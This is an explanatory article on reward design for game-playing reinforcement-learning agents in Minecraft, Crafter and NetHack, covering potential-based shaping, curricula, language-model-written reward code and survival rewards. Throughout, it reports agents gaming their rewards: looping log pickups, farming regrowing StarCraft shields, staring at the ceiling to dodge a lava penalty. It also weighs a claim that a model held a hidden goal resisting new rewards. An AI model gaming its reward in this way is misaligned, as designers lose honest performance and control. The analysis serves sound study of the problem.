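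The remedy is to give the agent a record of the rewards it has already received. One entrant, WinOrGoHome, added the current reward to its research-track agent's observations and gave its introductory-track agent a running count of every item obtained in the episode. The 2020 team HelloWorld divided each episode into stages according to the reward earned so far and trained a separate policy for each stage. The DreamerV3 environment gives the agent a second inventory list showing the largest quantity of each item it has held. A network with memory could in principle track this without the extra input, but it would have to learn to remember, for example, that the agent collected a log thousands of steps earlier.

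### Shaping rewards that cannot be farmed

Adding extra rewards to guide an agent is called reward shaping, and researchers ran into its problems long before anyone trained agents in Minecraft. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

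The slides present a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* has the same title. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look more promising. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus gains when it moves to a better state and pays when it moves to a worse one. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

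(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The +γΦ(s₁) and −γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, as does every later pair. In a game that never ends, this leaves only −Φ(s₀). That term depends only on the agent's starting state, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot change which policy is best.

In the log example, let the potential be 1 while the agent carries at least one log and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with one log, and γ is 0.997.

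| What the agent does | Additional rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the log | −0.003 at every step | −1 |
| Puts it down and leaves it | −1 once, then 0 | −1 |
| Puts it down and retrieves it every 100 steps | −1 for each placement, +0.997 for each retrieval | −1 |

Retrieving the log still earns the agent almost a full point, but this offsets what it lost by putting the log down. Single steps in a loop can earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people sometimes overstate this by claiming that a loop earns no shaping reward at all.

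Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original, can make a worse policy earn the most reward in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how that environment works. MineRL's once-only milestone rewards do not have the required form, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

A designer could derive milestone rewards from a potential function. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the potential may depend on all the states visited so far, so it could be the number of milestones reached. With a discount factor of 0.997, each new milestone would then add a little under 1 to the reward, and every other step would subtract 0.003 for each milestone already reached. An agent with eleven milestones would lose 0.033 per step, which over time cancels what it gained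 by reaching them.

If episodes end, the potential of every final state must also be zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Each step subtracts the potential granted by the step before, but no step follows the last one to do this. Under this rule, an agent that dies with eleven milestones loses all eleven points of potential. Otherwise, it would keep some of them and could benefit from ending an episode early in a promising state.

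The guarantee is that the best policy stays the best, not that the agent will find it. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, the shaping has exactly the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of future reward. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the agent has to unlearn if it is wrong.

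The ideal potential for each state is the best return achievable from it, but a designer who knew those returns would have little need to train the agent. In a small grid, the potential is easy to approximate. Klassen's slides describe experiments that based it on the estimated number of steps to the goal. In one version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and its state also recorded which flags it already had. Learning was much faster with these potentials. This estimate is harder to make in Minecraft, where the number of steps to a diamond is unknown while the diamond is still hidden underground.

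Researchers have also tried other ways to obtain the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a vision-language model to help obtain it, and relies on an earlier proof that the potential may change during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an earlier extension, a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and reports that another group showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the best policy. The 2022 group proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero by the end of training.

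The most serious limitation of potential-based shaping in a game without a win condition is that it can only supplement an existing reward. If the designer supplies only a potential, every policy earns the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. Shaping can help an agent obtain a diamond once someone has chosen the diamond as the goal. Milestone rewards already include a choice of goal, which is also why they can distort that goal.

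### Changing the payments as the agent learns

A fixed schedule keeps rewarding the agent for collecting logs long after it has learned to do so. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) studied what happens if the rewards, and the items the agent practises, change with its abilities. Their agent played a version of "Simon Says" in which it had five minutes to obtain a requested item, one of 107 ranging from dirt to diamond armour, for a reward of 1. It then received another request in the same world.

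Choosing target items at random worked badly. The agent learned to obtain only 17 items, all available on the surface, with "learned" meaning a success rate of at least 5%. Most targets were far beyond its ability, and it earned no reward when it happened to make a useful item that wasn't the target.

The researchers therefore added a bonus for obtaining any of the items, regardless of which one was requested. The bonus halved with each further copy of an item, and the agent received it only when it held more of that item than at any earlier time in the episode, so dropping something and picking it up again earned nothing. With this bonus the agent learned to obtain 43 items, including a few made of iron, but the bonus then distracted it from difficult requests because it could earn more by collecting all the easy items again.

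So they removed the bonus for any item that the agent could already obtain on request more than 10% of the time, and restored it if the agent's success rate fell back below that level. They could then make the bonus ten times as large without distracting the agent, and it learned to obtain about 70 items.

The last change concerned which items the program requested. Choosing items with intermediate success rates can waste a lot of practice on items the agent can't get better at. Jungle planks, for example, are available only in a jungle, so an agent that starts in one 20% of the time can't succeed more than 20% of the time, however well it plays. Kanitscheider and colleagues instead chose items by learning progress, the difference between a quickly updated average of the success rate and a slowly updated one. They devoted about 90% of the practice to the top fifth of items by learning progress,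 with extra weight for those the agent rarely obtained.

| Training method | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Random requests, no bonus | 17 |
| Random requests, bonus for all items | 43 |
| Random requests, bonus only for items not yet learned | About 70 |
| The same bonus, requests where success is rising | 79 |
| The same bonus, requests where success is rising or falling | 82 |

Training was much less stable when the program responded only to improvements, although the last two rows look nearly equal. If the agent got better at collecting saplings, the program assigned saplings more often, so the agent spent more time on the surface, improved at other surface items, and forgot how to mine. When the program also treated a fall in success as a reason for practice, it brought back the underground items before the agent forgot how to collect them.

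Each row comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. The researchers say runs varied little. The 5% threshold is also lenient, and the best agent learned only a few of the diamond items. Still, the improvement from 17 to 82 required no human recordings, and nobody had to decide the order in which the agent should learn the items. People did have to write the list of 107, and every item counted equally.

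### Reward code written by a language model

Someone has to write the code for intermediate rewards, discover how the agent exploits it, and repair it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, gave that work to GPT-4, a language model, which they used in three roles:

1. The Reward Designer receives a description of the task and of the information available, such as the nearest visible block of each type, the agent's health and its past positions. It writes a reward function in Python, with comments explaining its plan.
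2. The Reward Critic checks the code for errors and compares it with the plan. If it finds a fault, the Designer revises the code, for up to three rounds of review.
3. After the agent has trained on the reward, the Trajectory Analyzer reads the last 32 steps of ten failed runs, suggests why they failed, and sends advice to the Designer for the next version.

The language model chooses only the signs of the rewards. Their size is fixed at 1 for reaching the goal or suffering a disaster such as death, and at 0.1 for intermediate feedback. The code can also store information between steps, such as how far away a tree was a moment ago.

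In one task the agent started deep underground with an iron pickaxe and had to find diamond ore within 60,000 steps. The Designer's first reward encouraged movement, and the agent collected it by going back and forth. After the Analyzer detected this, the Designer rewarded visiting new places instead. The Analyzer then found that the agent was dying in lava, so the Designer added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent avoided the penalty by looking at the ceiling or the floor, which also kept it from exploring. A fourth version restricted how far up or down the agent could look, and it learned to turn away from lava and keep searching.

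Li and colleagues started with an agent that had learned to imitate 153 hours of another program's play, then trained it further with different rewards. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Further training | Died | Escaped lava | Found diamond ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| Reward for success only | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Designer only | 58.2 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| Designer and Critic | 49.3 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
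| Designer and Analyzer | 47.8 | 64.8 | 43.1 |
| All three | 45.2 | 70.0 | 45.2 |

The language model's first attempt at a reward made the agent worse than it was before further training. Most of the improvement in avoiding lava came from having the model read the failed runs. Rewarding only success did far more harm than that first attempt. The agent often got stuck looking upwards, unable to break the blocks around it, and survived mainly because it hardly moved. GROW also started from an agent trained by imitation and did well with only a success reward, but its tasks took a few hundred steps rather than the tens of thousands needed here.

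Li and colleagues used the method to improve four steps in the full task of obtaining a diamond, starting with an empty inventory: collecting logs, stone, iron ore and the diamond itself. The success rate rose from 28.8% to 36.5% in forests and from 0% to 28.1% on plains, where trees are scarce. The program that had supplied the recorded play succeeded 55% of the time, but it used hand-written controls and information about surrounding blocks that the trained agent didn't have.

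These rewards lack the protection of potential-based shaping. The Designer's reward for approaching a tree is positive when the agent gets closer and negative when it moves away. Its size doesn't depend on how far the agent moves, so it is not a difference of potentials. An agent could therefore gain net reward by running away from the tree in a few long steps and returning in many short ones. The Analyzer might catch this, but at twenty steps per second it receives less than two seconds of each run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss slower failures, such as circling around lava.

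Wang and colleagues examined this kind of method more closely in 2026, mainly in a set of small grid puzzles called MiniGrid, so their results may not carry over to Minecraft. They found two common faults in rewards that a language model writes in one attempt. One is reward flooding, where the agent keeps collecting intermediate rewards without finishing the task, as in the log loop. The other is basing the reward on a wrong interpretation of the game's data. On a puzzle with a key and a locked door, the success rate rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the language model had revised its reward using reports from short training runs.

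Their control experiments suggest that the revision itself is less important. Much of the advantage disappeared when they warned the model about the common faults before its first attempt. They also compared one attempt with repeated revision, using matched instructions, for three language models on two puzzles, and none of the six differences was statistically reliable. Li and colleagues had deliberately left advice such as "avoid lava" out of the task description, so adding one sentence to the prompt might have provided some of what their Analyzer discovered.

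In Minecraft, newer agents have surpassed Auto MC-Reward in some respects without using its method. CrossHA and GROW learn short skills without intermediate rewards, which removes the need to write such rewards and the risk that an agent will exploit them. Claude Opus 5.5 got well past the diamond stage with automated tools and a game that paused during its reasoning.

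## Rewards from survival and other in-game statistics

Milestone rewards require someone to write a list of stages. A designer can avoid this by using numbers that the game already updates as it runs, such as health, experience points or a score. These numbers usually change long before the agent completes a stage, so the agent gets feedback early. But they don't specify what the agent should do, and it will learn whatever behavior raises the number most easily.

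The designer can reward the current value of a statistic at every step, or only its change since the last step. A Minecraft player has up to 20 health points, so rewarding the current value gives an unhurt agent 20 per step, mostly for being alive. If the reward is the change, the agent gets nothing while its health stays the same, loses 3 when a zombie takes 3 points, and gets 3 back as it heals. Without discounting, the changes over an episode add up to the final value minus the starting value. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation to avoid changing which policies are optimal.

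The protection disappears if the designer rewards changes in only one direction. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some of those shields grow back, but the agents lost no reward when this happened. They learned to leave such enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again.

### The cheapest way to raise each number

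| Statistic | What the designer hopes for | What an agent can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Time alive | Finding food and shelter | Dig a hole, seal it and stand still |
| Health regained | Eating and resting | Jump off a ledge, heal, and jump again |
| Health lost or death, as a penalty | Avoiding danger | Stay in a safe place and attempt nothing |
| Experience points | Fighting, mining and smelting | Stand where monsters keep appearing and kill them one by one |
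| Distance walked | Travel | Walk in circles |
| Area explored | Finding useful places | Run in a straight line past everything useful |
| Score | Good play in general | Repeat the easiest thing that scores |

The sealed hole works well in Minecraft because a player who stands still hardly gets hungry. Hafner designed Crafter to rule this out. The player's food, water and rest run down over time, and health starts to drop once any of them reaches zero, so an agent that does nothing dies.

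Experience points have a different problem, because players are supposed to spend them. If the reward is the change in experience points, an agent loses reward whenever it enchants a sword, even though the enchanted sword makes the agent stronger.

Agents can also learn different behavior from the same reward, depending on what they start with. Küttler and colleagues trained NetHack agents to eat. Monks and tourists start the game with food, so they can earn reward by eating all of it immediately, at the risk of choking to death. Agents playing valkyries and wizards had to hunt, which they learned slowly. The valkyrie ended up surviving longest, 1,713 steps on average.

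Combining several statistics into one reward can make these shortcuts less effective. An agent that stays in a sealed hole earns nothing for exploration, and one that runs in a straight line loses health. But the designer must decide how much exploration should make up for a lost health point.

### Crafter's health term

Crafter gives the agent +1 for each new achievement, +0.1 for each health point gained, and −0.1 for each health point lost. The player has at most nine health points and dies at zero, so the health rewards add up to −0.9 over a life that starts at full health and ends in death. Hafner left out a separate penalty for dying because the lost health already provides one.

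Losing all its health when it dies therefore lowers the agent's reward by 0.9, slightly less than one achievement adds. Dying also ends the agent's chance to unlock more achievements, which is a much larger loss if ten are still within reach and no loss if it has already unlocked all it can. Because each achievement counts only once, the agent has less reason to stay alive as the episode goes on.

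Even so, agents can learn survival skills that this reward doesn't explicitly target. Hafner trained an algorithm called DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, fifty times the benchmark's usual limit. At night the agent learned to hide from zombies in caves, or to dig its own and close the entrance with stones. It also sometimes planted saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit. Building a shelter doesn't earn an achievement directly, as eating and drinking do, but it helps because an agent that survives the night can unlock more achievements in the morning.

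One achievement rewarded the agent for waking up, which was meant to test more directly whether it could sleep safely. An agent choosing random actions unlocked it in 93.6% of episodes, compared with 73% for human experts. The sleep action works as soon as the player is slightly tired, so the random agent was probably taking short naps. A program can easily detect waking up, but this isn't good evidence that the agent found somewhere safe to sleep.

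Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, report an agent that earns more reward than human experts after a million steps in Craftax-classic, a faster near-copy of Crafter. The agent trains both in the game and in a world model, a network that predicts what the game will do next. In the table, reward is a percentage of the maximum, and the score is Crafter's geometric mean, which gives more weight to rare achievements.

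| Player | Reward (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10 | 1.6 |
| DreamerV2 | 41 | 10.0 |
| DreamerV3 | 53.2 | 14.5 |
| Dedieu and colleagues, without a world model | 55.5 | 16.8 |
| Dedieu and colleagues, with a world model | 67.4 | 27.9 |
| Human experts | 65.0 | 50.5 |

The best agent slightly exceeds the experts on reward but has little more than half their score. This can happen when an agent never unlocks some achievements. A hypothetical agent that unlocked 15 achievements in 98% of episodes and never unlocked the other seven would earn 67% of the maximum reward but score only about 22%. The experts were less consistent, but they unlocked every achievement at least once in their 100 recorded games. They found a diamond in 12% of games and ate a plant they had grown in 8%.

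Some of the difference between people and agents comes from how Hafner measures the score. An agent's score includes every training episode, even the earliest, while the experts had hours of practice before recording began.

Papers on Crafter also test agents under different conditions. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares agents after 10 million frames instead of one million. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) removes the survival requirements because they are too difficult for current agents, and reports that this generally improves performance. That is a reasonable way to study crafting, but it makes the game easier, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from standard Crafter.

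### NetHack's score

NetHack agents usually receive the change in the game's score as their reward at each step, so their undiscounted return is the final score. The score counts depth, kills, gold and what the player has learned about potions, scrolls and wands. It combines several of the statistics above, using weights that the game's developers chose for human players.

The agents that stayed on the early levels in the 2021 competition exploited a weakness in those rates. Monsters near the surface are fairly weak and more continue to arrive, so an agent can keep earning points there. Going deeper also earns points but exposes the agent to monsters that could end the episode.

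Küttler and colleagues compared rewarding agents for their score with rewarding them for seeing new parts of the dungeon. After a billion steps of training, their monk reached dungeon level 5.4 on average with the score reward and 5.5 with the exploration reward. The explorers would look worse judged by score alone, although they got just as far. They had lower scores and less experience, probably because they avoided fights. Avoiding fights can be sensible, since NetHack creates stronger monsters as the player gains experience, and some people delay gaining experience levels for that reason.

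A NetHack agent trained on score and playing as a monk averaged 748 points. In the 2021 NetHack competition, the best neural agents had a median score nearly five times that of the 2020 baseline, according to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022). The best hand-coded program's median was almost three times that of the best neural entry, and hand-coded programs took the top three places.

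Later researchers trained a network to imitate a hand-coded program, and the network scored about 5,000 when playing as a monk. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, trained this network further by reinforcement learning, but its performance got worse. When they added a penalty for choosing actions differently from the original network, its score rose to more than 10,000.

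They traced the decline to forgetting. At first the agent rarely left the top level of the dungeon, so training adjusted its behaviour there and damaged skills it needed only on deeper levels. The reward made this worse for one skill, solving the boulder puzzles in a side branch called Sokoban. Solving them helps a player later but brings no immediate reward, so without the penalty the agent turned to actions that brought reward sooner.

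The kind of actions an agent uses also affects how much it can learn from the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* trained two small language models on changes in score, using either single commands or a library of 78 coded skills, such as exploring a level or fighting. With the same number of training updates, the models using skills gained 7.2 times as many dungeon levels on average. When an agent makes little progress on a score reward, the cause may therefore be its controls rather than the reward.

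*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent language models could improve at NetHack without further training. Each model played ten games, then studied them and revised its notes, strategies and tools before playing ten new ones. Over 40 rounds, Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. Claude Opus 5's rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from about 570 to 420. These scores aren't directly comparable with the monk's because the agents and conditions differ.

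The agents' scores are all far below those of winning players. Küttler and colleagues report that players who complete NetHack finish with scores from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. An expert can win while keeping the score low, so a higher score need not mean better play, even among winners.

### A survival reward for Minecraft

Minecraft has no built-in score of this kind, so a designer who wants an agent to survive has to decide how much reward each outcome is worth relative to the others. A small research team did this in a study posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. They started with a version of VPT, OpenAI's model trained to imitate human players, that had already been trained with rewards to make a diamond pickaxe. They then trained it with the reward below. The last column converts each amount into time alive, at twenty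 steps per second.

| Event | Reward | Equivalent time alive |
|---|---|---|
| Being alive | 0.0002 per step | — |
| Entering a new area of 4 × 4 blocks | 2 | 8 minutes |
| Losing one health point | −2 | 8 minutes |
| Discovering a new biome, such as a desert or jungle | 100 | 7 hours |
| Dying | −300 | 21 hours |

The reward is mainly for exploration, with a penalty for getting hurt. The penalty for one death equals the reward for 1.5 million steps alive, mainly because staying alive earns so little. An agent that spends a whole twenty-minute Minecraft day in a sealed hole earns 4.8. An agent walking across new land would earn about 2,400 in the same time, since a walking player covers about four blocks a second and so enters roughly one new area per second.

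That makes the sealed hole unattractive during the day. At night, the better choice depends on how dangerous the surroundings are. An agent needs 150 new areas, or about two and a half minutes of walking, to make up for one death. If it usually survives longer than that in the dark, it should keep walking; otherwise it should hide until morning, as a sensible human player would. So the reward can favour shelter at night without including a term for it.

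The biome reward encourages more risk. Suppose the agent can run through dangerous ground into a new biome, with probability p of dying on the way but only after collecting the reward. Ignoring later rewards, the run has an expected value of

100 − 300p

which is positive if p is below one third. An agent that starts at full health and dies from injuries also loses 40 for the damage, which lowers the limit to 29%. Later rewards lower it further, because a dead agent can't explore. At γ = 0.999, continuing to earn 2 per second is worth about 100. Adding that to the 300 for death, and ignoring the damage, brings the limit down to one in four. A person who wanted the agent to survive would probably not accept a 25% risk of death to look at a desert.

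Discounting can make the agent even more reckless. At γ = 0.999, the penalty for dying one minute in the future is discounted to about 90, less than the reward of 100 for reaching a biome now. Staying alive forever without exploring is worth 0.0002/(1 − 0.999) = 0.2, a tenth of the reward for one new area. The conversion into hours alive therefore greatly overstates the survival reward for an agent with this discount factor.

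According to the team, the trained agent learned to reach unexplored areas, avoid monsters, drowning and falls, and behave differently by day and by night. They say it moved around the terrain and avoided monsters much better than the model they started with. But they describe the behaviour only in words, without survival times or death rates that would show how large the improvement was. They also say they lacked the time to examine misaligned behaviour exhaustively. Because they changed the reward and the starting times at the same time, their result doesn't show how much each contributed.

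### Too little practice at night

The team changed the starting times because of a bias in the training data. An agent is more likely to die at night, when more monsters appear and it's harder to see. Death ends the episode, and the next one normally starts in daylight, so an agent that is worse at surviving the night gets less practice at it.

Suppose day and night last ten minutes each, and the agent never dies in daylight but survives for two minutes on average in the dark. If every episode starts at dawn, the agent gets ten minutes of daylight for every two minutes of night, so only a sixth of its experience comes from the night, although night is half of the game. A larger penalty for death wouldn't correct this directly, because it changes how much reward the agent loses by dying, not how much practice it gets at night.

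The team started 70% of episodes at a random time of night and 30% at a random time of day. In this example, the agent would still spend two minutes per episode in the dark, but its average time in daylight would fall from ten minutes to about three, so night would make up about 40% of its experience.

As a side effect of the correction, an agent that starts at night with nothing can practise running away and hiding, but not spending the day collecting wood, food and stone before the monsters come. To learn to prepare, it needs episodes that start in the morning and continue past sunset.

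### Collecting items without learning to survive

In a second experiment, the team tested whether an agent would learn to survive if it was rewarded only for collecting items. This was plausible because an agent that stays alive can collect more. The agent earned 1 point each for common materials such as wood, dirt and stone, 5 for coal, iron ore and planks, and 25 for rarer materials. It earned nothing for eating, building a shelter or avoiding damage.

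The agent collected common and rare materials well, but it did not learn to eat or build shelters, and it kept dying from hunger or dangers at night. The team concluded that the connection between collecting items and surviving was too indirect for the agent to discover, and that the starting model had learned little about food or shelter.

The reward also gives the agent little reason to look for that connection. A log earns 1 point and makes four planks worth 5 each, so chopping a tree and crafting planks earns 21 points per log, nearly as much as a rare material. The agent can do this from the first minute without any plan for the night. Hunger becomes dangerous much later, so the agent would be eating for the sake of distant rewards. These have almost no influence on its training, because at γ = 0.999 a reward ten minutes away counts for about six millionths of its value.

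The Crafter agent did learn to build shelters without a direct reward for them. But it trained for 50 million steps in a much simpler game, where hunger and thirst set in sooner and the first meal and the first drink each earn a point. The Minecraft result is therefore weak evidence that collection rewards can't teach survival, but it does show that an agent may fail to discover a useful intermediate goal.

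### The iron sword curriculum

The third experiment gave the agent a longer task, making an iron sword. The team divided it into five phases, each with rewards for different materials, and started each phase with the network trained in the previous one. They subtracted 0.1 from the reward at every step to encourage speed, and 50 if the agent died. The agent made no meaningful progress. It either continued to behave like the original model or began to wander at random, even after the team tried a wide range of training settings.

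The team intended the rewards to leave no incentive for anything except the current task, but the penalties mistakenly give an agent that can't yet do the task a reason to die quickly. At 0.1 per step, the agent loses 50 points in 500 steps (25 seconds), as many as it loses by dying. An agent that doesn't expect to find any of the rewarded materials can therefore lose less by dying immediately than by continuing to search. Discounting doesn't solve this, because at γ = 0.999 the step penalty still adds up to 100 for an agent that goes on forever, twice the penalty for dying.

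The team suggests instead that the model failed because it contains a mesa-optimizer, which means that the trained network itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal can differ from the reward. On this view, the model had acquired the goal of imitating its earlier behaviour and kept pursuing it despite the new rewards. If that were true, changing the reward might not be enough to correct such a system, whether in Minecraft or elsewhere.

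But one simpler explanation is that the agent rarely reached the rewards. It started as a VPT model that had learned early play from recordings. Before any reward training, it could obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, but not iron. A reward for an item the agent never obtains can't change its behaviour, whether or not the agent has a goal of its own. The team acknowledges that the agent was very unlikely to find the necessary actions by chance.

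The amount of training was also tiny. The team reports 10,000 steps per phase, with ten copies of the game running at once. If each copy ran for all 10,000 steps, the five phases total 500,000 steps, or about seven hours of play. OpenAI used nearly 17 billion frames to train VPT to make a diamond pickaxe, more than 30,000 times as many.

Like Wołczyk and colleagues, the team also added a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the network, to prevent forgetting. If the penalty is strong and the reward is rare, the agent should keep its old behaviour. If the penalty is weak, random changes during training can destroy the old skills before the agent finds anything better. The team observed both outcomes when they varied the strength of the penalty and other settings. An agent with a stable goal of its own should have kept pursuing it when the penalty was weak, but this agent seemed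 to wander randomly.

Wołczyk and colleagues' results show how much damage forgetting can do without any hidden goal. Their NetHack agent lost skills because training in unrelated situations changed its network. The Minecraft team's penalty might not have prevented this, since in each phase it only discouraged differences from the previous phase's network. If the first phase had damaged a skill, the penalty in the second would have protected the damaged version.

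The team's own survival experiment is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the model resists new rewards. A closely related model changed its behaviour in that experiment, apparently because the reward was easy to find. It could already walk, and it earned reward for almost every second it walked into new territory. The sword curriculum, by contrast, rewarded things the agent could rarely do.

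The model may have had a goal of its own, but the experiment provides no specific evidence for one. A better test would give the agent iron ore, fuel and a furnace, reward it for making an ingot, and let it practice enough to succeed sometimes. If it learned to make ingots, the original problem was probably that it couldn't reach the reward. The team's explanation would become much more plausible if the agent kept ignoring a reward it had earned many times, and found new ways to return to its old activities when the researchers blocked the usual ones.

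## How agents learn the skills that the reward does not mention

DreamerV3, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without any human recordings, could earn at most twelve item rewards in an episode of 36,000 steps. None of them was for recognising a tree, keeping the crosshair on its trunk or staying away from lava. The agent needed these skills to collect the rewards, but it earned nothing for a log until it had found a tree, walked to it and broken a block of its trunk.

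Agents that get far in Minecraft learn most of these skills from something other than the reward. DreamerV3 learned by predicting what it would see next, and OpenAI's VPT learned by imitating people. In October 2026, four agents running on a general AI model killed the Ender Dragon using what the model had already learned about the game. The experiments also give some idea of how much the agents learned from the reward itself in each case.

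### Predicting the next picture

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3 as three networks that train at the same time:

- The world model compresses each observation into a short code. From that code, its memory of earlier steps and the agent's action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also has to rebuild the original picture and inventory from the code.
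- The critic estimates the return the agent can expect from each situation.
- The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions.

Most of the information comes from rebuilding the pictures. Each picture has 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, so the world model has more than 440 million numbers to reproduce in a full episode. Most of them are redundant, but they still contain far more information than twelve rewards. Even while the agent gets no reward, the network learns that a tree looks larger as the agent walks towards it and that planks disappear from the inventory when the agent crafts a table, because it needs both facts to predict the pictures well.

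The code must be simple enough to predict but still keep details, since a code without any would be perfectly predictable and useless. The researchers therefore stop training the code to be more predictable once the prediction error is small, so that the rest of the training improves how well the code keeps details.

The actor and critic then practise inside the world model instead of the game. Starting from a situation the agent has met in the game, the networks generate about 16 more steps, less than a second of play. That is usually too short to reach the next item, so the critic has to estimate the reward that comes afterwards. Suppose it has learned that standing at a furnace with iron ore and fuel is worth 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, a practice sequence that ends there after 16 steps is worth 0.997¹⁶ ≈ 0.95, and the critic raises its estimate for the starting point accordingly.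 A later 16-step sequence that ends at that starting point is then worth about 0.91. Over many sequences, one reward comes to affect the critic's estimates for situations thousands of steps earlier.

The agent can learn to avoid lava in the same way. When the world model predicts that an action will end the episode, the calculation counts all later rewards as zero. An agent that expects to collect more items therefore loses expected reward by stepping into lava, even though nobody wrote a rule about it. Without rewards to lose, the agent would have no reason to avoid dying, even if the world model predicted every death perfectly.

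The actor also receives a small bonus for varying its choices. The training algorithm scales down large returns but leaves small ones unchanged, so when rewards are rare, the bonus has more influence and the agent keeps exploring.

### What DreamerV3's reward contained

The full Minecraft reward at each step is

r = (listed items obtained for the first time in the episode) + 0.01 × (hearts restored − hearts lost)

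The twelve items come from the MineRL schedule, and each is worth a reward of 1. Hafner and colleagues say they did not investigate whether the health term helps.

A player has ten hearts, so losing all of them lowers the reward by only 0.1. But because of discounting, a diamond that the agent will find in 2,000 steps is worth 0.0025 now, a quarter of the penalty for losing one heart. During a long search, the health term may therefore give the agent more reason to avoid injury than the diamond does.

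The original version of MineRL ended the episode when the agent broke diamond ore, sometimes before it had picked up the diamond, which meant many successful agents never received the reward. The researchers removed this rule and ended episodes only at death or after 30 minutes.

Ten agents each trained for nine days on one graphics processor. All ten found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 1,400 hours of play. Three other algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, had the same reward and number of steps but never found a diamond.

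Finding a diamond once is much easier than finding one regularly. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that the agents obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. If every episode ran its full length, each agent would play about 2,800 of them, and even at that final rate it would obtain diamonds in only about eleven. The agent therefore probably had little chance to learn from the diamond reward. It had learned enough from the rewards for earlier items to sometimes find a diamond by exploring.

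The same version gives the average returns: 9.1 for DreamerV3, 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. DreamerV3 therefore collected about nine of the twelve items in a typical episode. Since the reward was the same, the difference must come from the algorithms. The world model is a plausible explanation, but this comparison doesn't isolate its effect. DreamerV3 also reuses its experience much more than PPO does, for example.

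Hafner and colleagues provide more direct evidence with an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributed. They tested two altered versions of the agent on 14 varied tasks. One version stopped using errors in predicting rewards and returns to train how the world model encodes observations, and the other stopped using errors in reconstructing the observations. Performance depended mostly on learning from reconstruction, which uses no reward, although learning from reward and return predictions helped further on some tasks.

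The experiment shows that DreamerV3 learned to perceive its surroundings mainly through prediction and needed the reward mostly to decide what to do. It doesn't show that an agent can learn without a reward, because the reward still trained the actor and critic in both versions. The result is an average over 14 tasks, so the balance between prediction and reward could be different in Minecraft alone.

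### Blocks that break faster

The world model can't help much with breaking the first log, because the agent has never seen a log break. Breaking one takes 60 steps of uninterrupted striking. An agent that strikes on a random half of its steps has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of doing this. DreamerV3 chooses one of 25 actions at each step, so its chance at the start would be even lower, about 10⁻⁸⁴. Hafner and colleagues give a figure of 10⁻⁵⁶⁰ because they assume that breaking a log takes 400 steps. Either way, the agent has practically no chance of succeeding by acting at random.

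The researchers therefore followed Kanitscheider and colleagues in making blocks break within a few steps. If a log takes three steps, an untrained agent facing a tree has a one in 15,625 chance of choosing the right action three times in a row. That is still unlikely, but it will happen many times in 100 million steps.

Hafner and colleagues argue that learning to hold down a button is not what makes Minecraft an interesting challenge. This is reasonable if the aim is to study how agents explore and plan, and the altered game is still hard, since the other three algorithms failed at it. But the agent did not have to learn this skill from the reward or the world model. It also did not have to learn to use the crafting menu, because it could craft each item with a single command. The agent did learn "from scratch" in the sense that it used no human recordings, but it learned an altered version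 of the game that people play.

### Copying people from video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained the agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, at the normal block-breaking speed. Such an agent could imitate the enormous amount of Minecraft video that people have posted online, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. To solve this, the team first paid people to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements.

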